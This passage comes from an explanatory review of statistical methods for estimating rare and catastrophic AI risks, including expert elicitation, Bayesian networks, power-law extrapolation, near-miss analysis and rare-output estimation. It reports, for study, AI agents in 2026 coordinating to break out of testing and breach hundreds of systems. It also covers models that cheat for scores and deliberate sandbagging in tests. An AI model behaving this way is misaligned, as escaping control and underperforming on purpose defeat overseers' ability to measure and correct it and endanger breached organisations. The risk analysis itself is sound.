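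*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios. It uses tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of hacking competition problems, and BountyBench, a benchmark that uses real software vulnerabilities. Experts estimated the chance of each step given success at the previous one and a given level of AI capability. The shared capability level accounts for some of the correlation between steps, but the model leaves out other connections. For example, a higher chance of success would probably attract more attackers.

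The work is slow. Of 43 cybersecurity experts invited, nine took part, and they covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. With ten factors and five levels of AI capability, each expert had to give as many as 50 estimates per round. One expert gave a value that was one third of the estimate without AI, apparently because they had overlooked it. Another gave the same answer for every level of capability.

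To cover all nine scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different cybersecurity experts. On the ransomware scenario, its probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and always within 15%. But its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. Because these quantities are multiplied together, halving three of them reduces the expected loss to an eighth. The human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the model's.

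Nobody knows which estimate is closer to the truth. The simulated experts agreed with one another more than the human experts did, but that could be because the same model produced all their answers. Workshop participants also worried that the method was circular, because a language model would be helping to judge the danger of systems like itself. A more capable model might give biased answers if it recognized the purpose of the questions.

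The results suggested that the best AI systems of October 2025 increased the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in phishing by amateurs. AI seemed to reduce the expected loss in the other two, espionage by top state hackers and ransomware attacks on large companies. Claude's explanation was that the tools would hinder the attackers, but Murray and colleagues traced part of the drop to the shape of Claude's distributions.

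They calculate the mean of a quantity from its lowest value a, most likely value m and highest value b:

(a + 4m + b) / 6

Suppose that without AI the damage from an attack is most likely $2 million, with a range from $1 million to $21 million and a mean of $5 million. If an estimator then raises the most likely value to $2.5 million but narrows the range to between $1 million and $4 million, the mean falls by half, to $2.5 million, even though the estimator meant to describe a slightly worse attack.

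The researchers call these results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. The method also tends to understate the risk from heavy-tailed harms, because the experts' ranges describe uncertainty about an average rather than the spread of individual outcomes. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling extreme losses separately.

They did find some evidence that expert review catches bad inputs. They falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a model before sending it to a reviewer, who objected to all three. The test involved one person and shows only that he could spot numbers that looked wrong to a specialist. The team hopes to run a better test of the method by publishing predictions before a controlled study of how much AI helps hackers.

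More detail doesn't necessarily improve a model. Narrow steps are easier to match with a benchmark, but two experts may imagine different attacks when they estimate the same step, and the combined result may not match any real attack. Workshop participants warned that detailed models built on sparse data can look more accurate than they are, and favoured comparing several models with different assumptions. The same defence might be the most effective in two models that give different estimates of yearly losses, and that may be all a decision-maker needs to know.

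### Networks for setting risk thresholds

AI developers commonly promise to take extra precautions once a system reaches a dangerous level of capability, but they describe that level with words such as "meaningful" or "significant". *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing these words with probabilities from a Bayesian network. In its phishing example, the nodes include the availability of AI tools, the quality of filters and the increase in the number of phishing attacks. New evidence about any of these, such as the result of a red-team test in which specialists try to misuse a system, changes the probability that the overall risk has become intolerable.

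An analyst can also use the network to infer causes from outcomes, such as whether better AI tools or weaker filters are the more likely explanation for a sudden rise in successful attacks. The analyst can also vary one node at a time to find which change would bring the risk closest to the threshold.

The number of probabilities such networks need grows quickly as nodes gain parents. A node with four possible states and three parents, each also with four states, needs a separate distribution for each of 64 combinations of parent states. That is 192 probabilities, because the fourth in each distribution follows from the other three. With five such parents, the node would need 3,072. Standard networks also can't contain loops, which makes it hard to represent attackers and defenders who respond to each other.

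Even a good network can't show how much risk is intolerable. Jackson and colleagues consider that a question for society and point out that people exposed to AI-assisted attacks have little control over the companies and governments whose choices affect them.

### Priors at every node

Decomposition replaces a single prior with many. Each node without parents needs a prior distribution, and every other node needs one for each combination of its parents' states. Jackson and colleagues suggest counting an expert's opinion about a node as a chosen number of virtual observations.

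If a step has never been observed, the problem of zero-event data returns. The choice between the uniform and Jeffreys priors then changes the estimate for the whole chain by a factor of about two, however good the data on the other steps are.

Priors that look neutral for each step can also combine into a strong prior on the probability of the catastrophe. The table shows the prior for the whole chain when every step has an independent uniform prior.

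| Steps in the chain | Mean probability of the catastrophe | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 19% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 0.34% |
| 10 | 0.10% | 0.006% |

If each step toward a catastrophe gets an independent prior with a mean of 50%, describing the same danger in ten steps instead of two makes its average estimated probability 256 times lower, even though the analyst has learned nothing new about it. For a six-step chain to start with a 50% chance of catastrophe, each step would need a prior mean of about 89%. It is therefore worth calculating the probability of catastrophe that the priors imply before adding any data, and changing the priors if nobody would defend the result.

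Another prior covers the chance that the tests supplying the data understate an AI system's abilities. A tester may fail to bring out some of them, or the system may deliberately perform badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Either problem would lower the estimates in every scenario at once. If there is a 20% chance that the tests have missed abilities that make the risk ten times higher, the expected risk is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10, or 2.8 times the estimate. Murray and colleagues expect the estimated probability of such a failure to matter more than every other parameter in their models.

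## Estimating a catastrophe from smaller harms and near misses

Breaking a catastrophe into steps means estimating the probability of some events that have never happened. An analyst can also start from events that have happened, such as AI accidents with fewer deaths, or near misses, in which something went badly wrong but didn't cause an accident. There are more of these to count. To estimate the probability of a catastrophe from them, the analyst has to assume how small events are related to large ones, and that assumption often affects the estimate more than the count does.

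### Extending the curve of smaller harms

Large earthquakes and wars are rarer than small ones, and the decline often follows a fairly regular curve. A common choice for this curve is a power law. If R(x₀) is the yearly rate of events with at least x₀ deaths, the rate of events with at least x deaths is

R(x) = R(x₀) × (x₀ / x)^γ

The tail exponent γ sets how quickly events become rarer as they get larger. With an exponent of 1, events with ten times as many deaths are a tenth as frequent. With an exponent of 0.5, they are about a third as frequent.

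Suppose AI causes an event that kills at least 50 people once in ten years, and an analyst wants the rate of events that kill at least 800 million, a tenth of humanity. The ratio of 50 to 800 million is 0.0000000625. Under a power law with an exponent of 1, the yearly rate is a tenth of that ratio, or about 6 in a billion. With an exponent of 0.5, it is a tenth of the ratio's square root, or 2.5 in 100,000, which is 4,000 times higher.

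A short record gives only a rough estimate of the exponent. The standard estimate is the number of events divided by the sum of ln(x/x₀) over all of them, and its standard error is roughly the exponent divided by the square root of the number of events. For example, for five invented events with 60, 80, 120, 250 and 900 deaths, the logarithms add up to 6.03, so the exponent is 5/6.03, or 0.83, with a standard error of 0.37. Lowering the exponent by one standard error gives a yearly rate of 5 in 100,000, while raising it by one gives 2 in 10 billion, a difference of more than 200,000-fold. At one event in ten years, collecting these five would take half a century. If the true exponent were 1, narrowing the range to a factor of ten either way would take about 52 events, or five centuries.

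Averaging over exponents doesn't remove the problem. An analyst who thinks 0.5 and 1 are equally likely gets a mean rate of about 1.25 in 100,000, and nearly all of it comes from the exponent of 0.5. The estimate is therefore only as sound as her reasons for giving that exponent half the weight.

Extrapolation is difficult even when all the events come from one physical process. The forecasting group Samotsvety compared ways to estimate the chance of a solar storm as large as the Carrington event of 1859. David Roodman had fitted a curve to recent storms and extended its tail to get 0.7% per decade, with an uncertainty range reaching 11.9%. Laplace's rule, applied to the single storm of 1859, gives 11.3%, and a reconstruction of older storms gives 6.4%. If Roodman's central estimate is right, the chance of such a storm in the past 165 years was only 11%. Samotsvety's forecasters preferred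 the higher estimates.

### The dispute over extinction by war

A dispute on an effective altruism forum shows how much the choice of curve can matter. The researcher Stephen Clare had estimated about a 1% chance of an extinction-level war this century. He relied on a power law that the political scientist Bear Braumoeller fitted to past wars. Under that power law, a war has about a 3 in 10,000 chance of killing at least eight billion people.

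A critic repeated the exercise with yearly combatant deaths from 1816 to 2014, measured as a share of the world's population. The critic kept the worst tenth of the years, fitted 111 types of curve to them, assumed combatants made up half of all war deaths, and took the median result of the 100 best fits. The estimated chance of extinction by war was about 6 in 100 trillion per year, or once in 16 trillion years.

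Their different data hardly affected the results. The critic's power law, fitted to the same years, gave 0.0122% a year, close to the 0.0124% implied by Clare's estimate. The estimates differ by a factor of about two billion because of curves that bend downwards beyond the worst year on record. About a hundred of the curves fitted the record almost perfectly, yet their yearly chances of extinction ranged from zero to several percent.

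The method of averaging mattered even more. The arithmetic mean of the critic's 100 best fits was 0.13% a year, some 20 billion times the median. One participant argued for the mean, since only one curve can be right and the heavy-tailed ones account for most of the risk. The critic replied that using the mean ignores information from the very low estimates. As with rival priors, the mean is only as reliable as the weights given to the curves, and nobody has a reason to give every curve in a software library the same probability. The median also depends on the library, since it was zero unless the critic included at least 84 curves.

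Aaron Clauset, who studies the statistics of war, warned the critic that a close fit to the record is poor evidence about a heavy tail. He called the calculations "fun, but they are not science". One of the critic's checks was still useful. It showed that Clare's figure could be right only if a war that killed a tenth of humanity in a year had roughly a 15% chance of killing everyone. Clare found this framing compelling and allowed that his estimate might be ten times too high. But he doubted that past wars were the right guide, because new weapons and globalization had changed how large a war could become. He also objected that a prior of one in trillions would take an absurd amount of evidence to overcome.

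Another participant brought up asteroids. Impacts have killed so few people in the past 200 years that extrapolating from those deaths would make an impact that kills a billion people seem practically impossible. Astronomers get a better estimate from the asteroids they can see, including those that have never harmed anyone.

The critic answered that the war record includes events much closer to extinction than the asteroid record does. Extinction would kill about 300 times as many people as the worst year of war, which killed about 0.3% of humanity. For asteroids, the factor is at least ten million. This is a reasonable defence of using the method for wars, but it weakens the case for using it for AI, because going from 50 deaths to 800 million extends the curve 16-million-fold. The critic also agreed that deaths from cars and factory machines would be a bad basis for estimating extinction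 by AI, and considered past extinctions of species a better comparison.

The asteroid objection applies whenever the largest events have a cause of their own. Suppose ordinary AI accidents follow a power law with an exponent of 1, and there is also a separate 1 in 10,000 chance per year that AI systems escape human control and kill a tenth of humanity. The total yearly rate of such catastrophes is

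0.000000006 + 0.0001

The separate route contributes 16,000 times as much as the accidents. A complete record of smaller accidents would give an accurate estimate of the accidents' contribution but not of the separate route's.

### Near misses in reactors and spacecraft

Precursor analysis avoids fitting a curve across severities. The analyst collects near misses and asks of each one how likely it was to become an accident. With n near misses over an exposure of T, the estimated accident rate is

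(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / T

where each p is the chance that a particular near miss would have ended in an accident. Suppose 1,000 reactor-years produce 100 near misses with a chance of 1 in 10,000, ten with 1 in 1,000 and one with 1 in 100. Each group adds 0.01 to the sum, so the rate is 0.03/1,000, or 3 in 100,000 per reactor-year. With no accidents in that time, a direct estimate from the Jeffreys prior would be 50 in 100,000. The near misses lower it because they contain information about how well the safeguards work.

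The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has run an Accident Sequence Precursor program since 1979. Its analysts review events at American reactors and calculate the chance that each would have led to core damage. An event counts as a precursor if that chance is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the reactor vessel's steel lid down to a thin inner lining. The analysts put the chance of core damage at about 6 in 1,000.

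Such calculations can change the overall risk estimate. Minarick and Kukielka's 1982 report for the commission, which covered 1969 to 1979, estimated roughly 2 to 5 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years. The 1975 study that made fault trees popular had estimated about 1 per 20,000 reactor-years. Reviewers from the nuclear industry thought the 1982 figure was far too high.

Double counting can make an estimate too high. Suppose a reactor accident requires a loss of outside power while the backup generators are broken. Power fails once in ten years. The generators also break down once in ten years and take 0.01 years, or about four days, to repair, so they are out of order 0.1% of the time. The accident rate is therefore 0.1 × 0.001, or 1 in 10,000 a year. An analyst can get this rate by treating power failures as precursors, or by treating generator breakdowns as precursors,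 since each breakdown has a 0.1 × 0.01 chance of coinciding with a power failure. Adding the two estimates gives 2 in 10,000, because every accident is counted in both. Vicki Bier, a risk analyst who co-edited a 2004 volume on accident precursors for the US National Academy of Engineering, has worked on the statistics of dependent precursors like these.

Hindsight can push the estimate in either direction. People who know that an event ended safely tend to assume that it was bound to. Insulating foam had broken off the fuel tank on most earlier space shuttle flights for which photographs exist, and NASA managers came to see this as a maintenance problem. In 2003, foam damaged Columbia's wing, and the shuttle broke up on its return. After an accident, investigators can make the opposite mistake by searching the record for anything similar and treating each match as a narrow escape. The nuclear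 program guards against the first error with a fixed rule. Its analysts treat the failures that occurred as given, but assign every safeguard that worked its usual probability of failing.

A near miss can raise or lower the estimate, because it shows that near misses happen but also that this one was stopped in time. Suppose an analyst's estimate of how often near misses happen rests on two virtual events, and her estimate of how often they become accidents rests on ten. One more near miss multiplies the frequency by 3/2 and the chance of an accident by 10/11, so her estimated accident rate rises by 36%. If the two numbers were reversed, it would fall by 27%. A near miss therefore raises the estimate of someone who knew the safeguards well and expected few challenges to them, and lowers the estimate of someone who expected the challenges and doubted the safeguards.

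### The AI agent breaches of 2026

In late July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to insider.gr's Greek version of a *Bloomberg* article, the researchers running the test had not known about the break-in, and hundreds of agents had coordinated to reach the open internet. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that an investigation found the agents acted as a "collective". According to Harvard Gazette, agents built by OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta broke into hundreds of company and government systems in Australia and the United States during 2026.

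These breaches are obvious candidates for precursors of a catastrophe in which people lose control of AI. To use them in the formula, an analyst first has to decide what counts as one event. The table uses 300 as an invented figure for the "hundreds" of breached systems, and assumes that each counted event had a 1 in 100,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe.

| What counts as one event | Events in 2026 | Estimated catastrophes per year |
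|---|---|---|
| Each breached system | 300 | 0.003 |
| Each developer | 4 | 0.00004 |
| A cause shared by all four developers | 1 | 0.00001 |

Part of this 300-fold range comes from using the same chance of catastrophe in every row. If a whole episode had a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in catastrophe, each system breach within it must have had a much smaller chance. The count also affects how certain the estimate looks. A count of 300 independent events has a standard error of about 6%, compared with 50% for a count of four. If the 300 breaches fall into four equal groups with a correlation of 0.5 within each, they provide about as much information as eight independent events, by the formula for correlated trials.

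Whether the breaches had one cause or several depends partly on how developers train AI. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. If he is right, the breaches at different companies share a cause that better-sealed test environments would not fix. The investigations of the Hugging Face breach also found gaps in OpenAI's testing procedures. If such gaps explain most of the breaches, each company had a separate failure that it can repair.

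Disclosure complicates the count further. Other developers reported similar incidents soon after OpenAI did, which could mean that breaches had become common or that companies had become readier to look for them and admit to them. The expected number of reported breaches is

breaches × chance of detection × chance of disclosure

If the chance of disclosure rose from 20% to 80% over the summer, reports would quadruple even if the number of breaches stayed the same. Breaches can also go undetected, since OpenAI's researchers didn't know what their own agents were doing. An analyst should date each breach by when it happened and also count the test runs that went well. Even a complete count for 2026 might be a poor guide to 2027, because companies respond to breaches. OpenAI, for example, announced in September that it would pause training of its most advanced models.

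The hardest quantity to estimate is the chance that a breach becomes a catastrophe. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, say the Hugging Face breach followed almost the same arc as an attempted AI takeover. The agents ended up in control of the computers running their own test. The main escalations missing were treating people as obstacles to overcome and aiming to take over completely. A precursor analysis would need probabilities for those steps. At four incidents a year, a chance of 1 in 1,000 per incident gives 0.004 catastrophes a year, and a chance of 1 in ten million gives 0.0000004. Christiano says that no quantitative model or reference class can be used to estimate the chance of a takeover. He thinks developing AI as fast as possible would make one about as likely as a coin flip, but he bases this on judgement rather than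 a calculation from incidents.

The record of breaches alone can't supply the missing probability. None of the developers' four incidents became a catastrophe, so a uniform prior gives a chance of 1/6 for the next one. Multiplying by four incidents a year gives 0.67 catastrophes a year. Counting 300 breaches instead gives 300 × 1/302, or 0.99. Both figures are far too high. They are also close to the one event a year that the time-invariant version of Laplace's rule gives after a single year without a catastrophe, so counting near misses has added almost nothing to the direct estimate.

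Precursor analysis works better for reactors than for AI because reactor operators test pumps, valves and generators separately and know how often each fails. The closest equivalent for AI would be data on how often agents resist correction or hide what they are doing. Developers can get some of this data from model tests. The breaches are already more useful for estimating moderate harms, such as a cyberattack that causes billions of dollars in damage, than for estimating catastrophes, because fewer unobserved steps lie between a breach and that kind of damage.

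### Forecasts at several severities

Forecasters can judge small and large harms separately, without assuming a particular curve. The Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters to do this in the May and June 2026 survey of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The survey defined slow progress as AI remaining a capable assistant to human workers, and rapid progress as AI matching or surpassing the best people at mental and physical tasks by 2030. The table shows the median forecasts.

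| Event caused by AI | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | Experts | | 62% | |
| | Superforecasters | | 70% | |
| | General public | | 35% | |
| Death of more than a tenth of humanity, slow progress | Experts | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Death of more than a tenth of humanity, rapid progress | Experts | 1% | 5% | 10% |

If deaths alone define severity, the experts' forecasts for 2050 imply an extremely heavy tail, with an exponent between about 0.18 and 0.28. With an exponent of 0.5, their rate of smaller harms would imply only a 0.02% chance of the larger catastrophe by 2050, but they put that chance at 1% to 5%. Some of the smaller events would qualify through damage alone, and excluding them would lower the implied exponent further.

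Two explanations are plausible. The experts may believe that the worst outcomes have different causes from the smaller event. They most often expected the smaller event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, which may have little in common with a loss of control. Or the experts may have trouble estimating very small probabilities. The critic in the war dispute suspected that people tend to answer between 1% and 99% when they don't understand how an event would happen, and even 1% can be far too high. We can't tell from the forecasts alone which explanation is right.

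Some panelists also expected smaller disasters to serve as warnings that would lead governments to act before a tenth of humanity died. Extrapolating from a power law leaves out this effect, because it assumes that a higher rate of small harms means a higher rate of large ones. If warnings work, a world with several accidents of 50 deaths could be safer than one with none. The survey closed on 10 June, before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, so comparing its results with a later wave could show whether forecasters see such breaches as a sign of danger or as a useful warning.

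Forecasts for intermediate harms vary widely too. In 2024, Samotsvety's forecasters gave a 10% chance that AI would cause more than a million deaths in a single year within the next ten years, with individual answers ranging from 1% to 40%. They allowed an event to count in several categories. A biological weapon invented by AI and used in a world war would count as an AI disaster, a biological attack and a war, so adding up the categories would count the same deaths three times.

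*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* collected a distribution over severities for each risk. According to MIT FutureTech, its experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the years 2025 to 2030. The results show how much weight they put on the worst level, but the format may inflate that weight. An expert who answers in whole points can't express a chance between zero and 1%, and five labelled boxes encourage people to put something in each. The levels also mix different kinds of harm, so a curve fitted to deaths can't be compared directly with them. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists both a million deaths and the collapse of democratic norms as examples of catastrophic harm.

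### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute began publishing AI models' forecasts of risks at several levels of severity. According to its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), a group of leading models makes new forecasts every week. Each model chooses its own web searches and submits probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources. The models also forecast how the risks would change if AI progressed faster or slower than expected.

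The questions range from the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds to the death of a tenth of the world's population. Harford reports that the models' forecasts for AI killing roughly a billion people were less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. Their forecast for a catastrophe from any cause was 8.5% by 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the LEAP experts' overall figures for an AI catastrophe as 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, which are within the models' limits for AI. This is weak confirmation, because models that search the web can read the experts' published forecasts before making their own.

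Harford sees an advantage in the range of severities, since people can observe the smaller losses and may learn from them about larger ones. The questions about smaller losses do let people score the models within a few years. Suppose a model gives a 10% chance to each of 50 independent thousand-death events. If about five happen, that is good evidence that the model forecasts such events well. It would be evidence about the model's forecasts of a billion deaths only if the same causes produce both, or if the model's skill carries over from one to the other. Scoring the smaller forecasts alone can't test either assumption.

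Forecasts conditional on the pace of progress need separate testing. Astral Codex Ten reports that AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year earlier. The specialists it consulted expected gradual improvement but thought the models were still behind the best human forecasters on conditional questions. A model could therefore forecast next month's news very well and still estimate poorly how much a slowdown would reduce the risk.

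Averaging estimates from many language models doesn't guarantee independence either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put one survey question to 241 models from 33 developers. Almost all the answers gave loss of control as the most likely cause. More reasoning barely changed the estimates but widened their uncertainty, mostly towards higher risk. The answers shouldn't count as 241 separate observations, because the models were trained on much of the same writing about AI, much like experts who have read the same arguments.

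## Estimating rare model failures from limited tests

A developer can run an AI model thousands of times before releasing it, whereas nobody can rerun a war or a reactor accident to see how often it happens. But even a large test is tiny compared with real use. By the rule of three, a model that passes all of 1,000 tests could still fail on about 0.3% of uses. A model that fails on average once in a million uses has a 99.9% chance of passing all 1,000 tests, but would fail about 1,000 times in a billion uses.

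For a failure rate p, the chance of at least one failure in N independent uses is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If a model fails at a rate of one in a million uses, the chance of at least one failure is 0.1% over 1,000 uses, 63% over a million and nearly 100% over ten million. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that people query language models billions of times a day, so even a very low failure rate can mean failures every day.

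Estimating a rare failure rate by counting failures takes many tests. To estimate a rate p with a standard error of 10% of p, a tester needs about 100 failures, and therefore about 100/p tests. That is 100 million tests for a rate of one in a million. Published tests are much smaller. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites a study that found no misgrading by one model in 2,800 runs. That result is compatible with a rate of 0.1%, which would mean a million failures in a billion uses.

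### Getting more from small test sets

The textbook 95% interval for k failures in n tests is

k/n ± 1.96 × √(k/n × (1 − k/n) / n)

If k is zero, this interval contains only zero. Suppose an agent fails on 1% of tasks and many testers each run 100 of them. About 37% of the testers see no failures, and only 63% of all testers get an interval that contains the true rate. Intervals from a Beta posterior contain the true rate for 92% of the testers with a uniform prior and 98% with the Jeffreys prior. Angell and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson interval, which comes from exact binomial probabilities and contains the true rate at least 95% of the time. For ten failures in 10,000 answers, it runs from 0.048% to 0.18%.

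Test results from related tasks can also help estimate each task's failure rate. A hierarchical Bayesian model treats each task's failure rate as a draw from a shared distribution, such as Beta(a, b), and estimates a and b from all the results together. Suppose a developer tests an agent 1,000 times on each of ten kinds of task. The agent never fails on five kinds, fails once on each of three others, and fails three times on one and four times on another.

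The average is one failure per 1,000 tests, so a/(a + b) should be about 0.1%. If all ten kinds of task had the same failure rate, chance alone would give the failure counts a variance of about 1. The actual variance is 2, so the rates probably differ, and a distribution of about Beta(1, 999) fits both the average and the variance. Using it as the prior for each kind of task gives an estimate of 1/2,000, or 0.05%, for those without failures. For the kind with four failures, the estimate is 5/2,000, or 0.25%, instead of the observed 0.4%. A full analysis would also put a prior on a and b, because ten kinds of task are too few to estimate them precisely.

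Pooling also works across models, as METR found when it fitted its time-horizon curves. But pooling assumes that the tasks or models resemble one another. With the same Beta(1, 999) prior, a much more dangerous kind of task, on which the model failed 20 times in 1,000, would get an estimate of about 1%, half the observed rate of 2%. And if no kind of task has produced a failure, the results can't determine the parameter a, so the estimate again depends on a prior that the analyst chose.

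### Projecting from the riskiest queries

A test that records only whether each query led to a failure doesn't measure how likely that failure was, so two queries can both get safe answers even when one is far more likely to produce a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five open models. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most probable next word, it complied with 1.6% of them. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of them.

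The probability of a harmful answer to each query can therefore reveal a risk before the test produces a single failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these probabilities to forecast the risk at a larger scale:

1. Estimate, for each test query, the probability p that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour.
2. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
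3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of queries scoring at least that high.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n to forecast the riskiest of n queries.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the riskiest has a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 and the tenth riskiest has 1 in 10,000. Their values of −ln p are 6.91 and 9.21. If the line is drawn through just these two points, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the riskiest query's −ln p by 6.91/9.21, or 0.75. For 100,000 queries, the forecast is 6.91 × 0.75², or 3.89, which is a failure probability of about 2% for the riskiest query. For a million queries, it is about 5%.

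The straight line comes from extreme value theory, in which the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three shapes under fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape. If the real tail has another shape, or the test is too small to reach the part of the tail where the shape settles, extending the line will give a wrong estimate.

The researchers tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using four of Anthropic's models. They used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast 90,000. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the test queries instead of only the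 ten riskiest.

The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so if both figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that were off by more than a factor of ten must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful text, which takes little compute to calculate, rather than the total probability of all harmful answers the model could give. The largest projection covered three orders of magnitude, but going from 1,000 test queries to a billion uses would cover six.

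### Making a failure common and reweighting it

Importance sampling estimates a rare failure by running an altered model that fails more often and then correcting for the alteration. Each failing answer gets a weight w, which is the probability that the original model would write that answer divided by the probability that the altered model would. With k sampled answers, the estimated failure rate of the original is

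(sum of w over the failing answers) / k

This suits language models because they calculate a probability for every word they write, so a tester with access to both models can compute the weights exactly.

Suppose the original model fails once in 100,000 answers and the altered one fails once in ten. If every failure has become 10,000 times as probable, each failure gets a weight of 0.0001. A sample of 1,000 answers from the altered model will contain about 100 failures, so the estimate for the original model will be about 100 × 0.0001 / 1,000, or 1 in 100,000. The standard error is just under 10% of the estimate. Counting the original model's failures directly would require about 11 million answers for the same precision.

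Recent work on this problem builds on *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024). Wu and Hilton studied how often a random input makes a very small model choose a particular next word. They ran each model about 4.3 billion times to find the true rates, then gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs. Their importance sampling changed the mix of inputs instead of the model.

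Wu and Hilton compared importance sampling with extrapolation from the model's internal numbers just before it outputs a word. Their best extrapolation method splits these numbers into two parts, assumes that the parts vary independently, and recombines parts from different runs, so 65,536 runs give more than four billion combinations. Importance sampling was more accurate, and both methods beat direct counting. But importance sampling has to find examples of the failure. If a model turned every input into a scrambled code, finding an input that produces one particular code could be practically impossible, yet that code's probability would be easy to estimate by treating the codes as random.

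Angell and colleagues estimate the probability of whole harmful answers rather than single words. They shift the original model's internal activations so that it refuses less often, and they can blend the shifted model with the original so that every answer the original could give remains possible. Their estimates generally agreed with direct counts while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The comparison excluded queries with no failures in 10,000 direct samples, so it can't confirm the lowest estimates, some of which are below one in a billion.

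*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) checked much lower rates. The researchers trained the altered model to produce the event more often, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. They used mostly harmless events, such as a particular word appearing in the next 50, because their true rates can be calculated precisely from the model's word probabilities. For events with rates between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method cut computing time by a median factor of 5,670, including training time.

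The savings were much smaller for more complex events. When a text had to contain three particular words in any order, the largest saving was 11-fold. One of these events occurred in 0.66% of texts, and estimating it with the new method took about 150 times as much computing time as counting. An agent's failure may require a long series of actions, so it probably resembles these events more than the appearance of a single word.

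### Failures the altered model rarely produces

Importance sampling can badly underestimate the failure rate if the altered model rarely produces some kinds of failure. Suppose the failure that occurs once in 100,000 answers takes two forms, equally common in the original model. The altered model produces the first form in 10% of its answers but the second only once in a million. A sample of 1,000 answers will almost certainly contain only the first form, which gives an estimate of 1 in 200,000, half the true rate. The estimate will still look precise because the weights will all be similar.

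The second form appears in about one in 1,000 such tests. Its weight is 5, because the original model is five times as likely to produce it as the altered one. That single answer raises the estimate to about 0.5%, 500 times the true rate. The method is still correct on average over many tests, but a tester who runs only one will usually get an estimate that is too low.

Yang and colleagues warn that the observed weights can't prove that the altered model covers all the ways a failure can happen. They also found that squared relative error, a common measure of accuracy, can hide the problem. An estimate of zero has an error of only 1, while an estimate ten times too high has an error of 81. In one comparison, the event with the worst estimates appeared to improve the most, because most of those estimates were too low. They therefore measure error in factors of ten, which treats tenfold underestimates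 and overestimates as equally bad.

The method in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate* (ALE) is meant to avoid relying on overlap. Reichherzer and colleagues start with the difference between a model before and after training that made a failure rarer. They use this difference to create a series of altered models that increasingly reverse the training's effect, so the failure becomes more common. A scan that doesn't require judging answers helps them choose one altered model in which failures are frequent but their rate hasn't begun to level off. They then judge about 1,000 of that model's answers.

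The share of failures gives the rate at that point. The failing answers also show how quickly the rate changes, because the average change in the logarithm of their probabilities equals the slope of the logarithm of the failure rate. If P is the measured rate, s is the slope and d is the distance back to the model of interest, the estimate is

P × e^(−s × d)

In the main example, 124 of 1,024 answers were failures, a rate of 12.1%, and the distance to the safer model was 5.5 units. With a hypothetical slope of 1.5, the estimated rate would be 0.121 × e^(−8.25), or about 3 in 100,000. A 10% steeper slope would lower the estimate by a factor of 2.3. The method also assumes that the slope stays the same over the whole distance, including where failures are too rare to check.

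Reichherzer and colleagues compared ALE with reweighting on insecure code written by versions of Qwen3-8B. In one task, none of the insecure programs found by direct counting appeared among the altered model's failures. Reweighting those failures gave an estimate 77 times too low, while ALE's was 31% too high. Reweighting was usually more accurate where the altered model reproduced nearly all the insecure programs, and one ALE estimate there was five times too high. A tester can't easily use this overlap to choose between the methods, because measuring it requires the direct count that both are meant to replace.

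| Study | Rates tested | Source of the true rates | Samples per estimate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion | 4.3 billion random inputs | 65,536 | Importance sampling best of the methods tried |
| Angell and colleagues | Down to about 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 answers per query | 500 to 1,000 | Generally agrees with direct counts |
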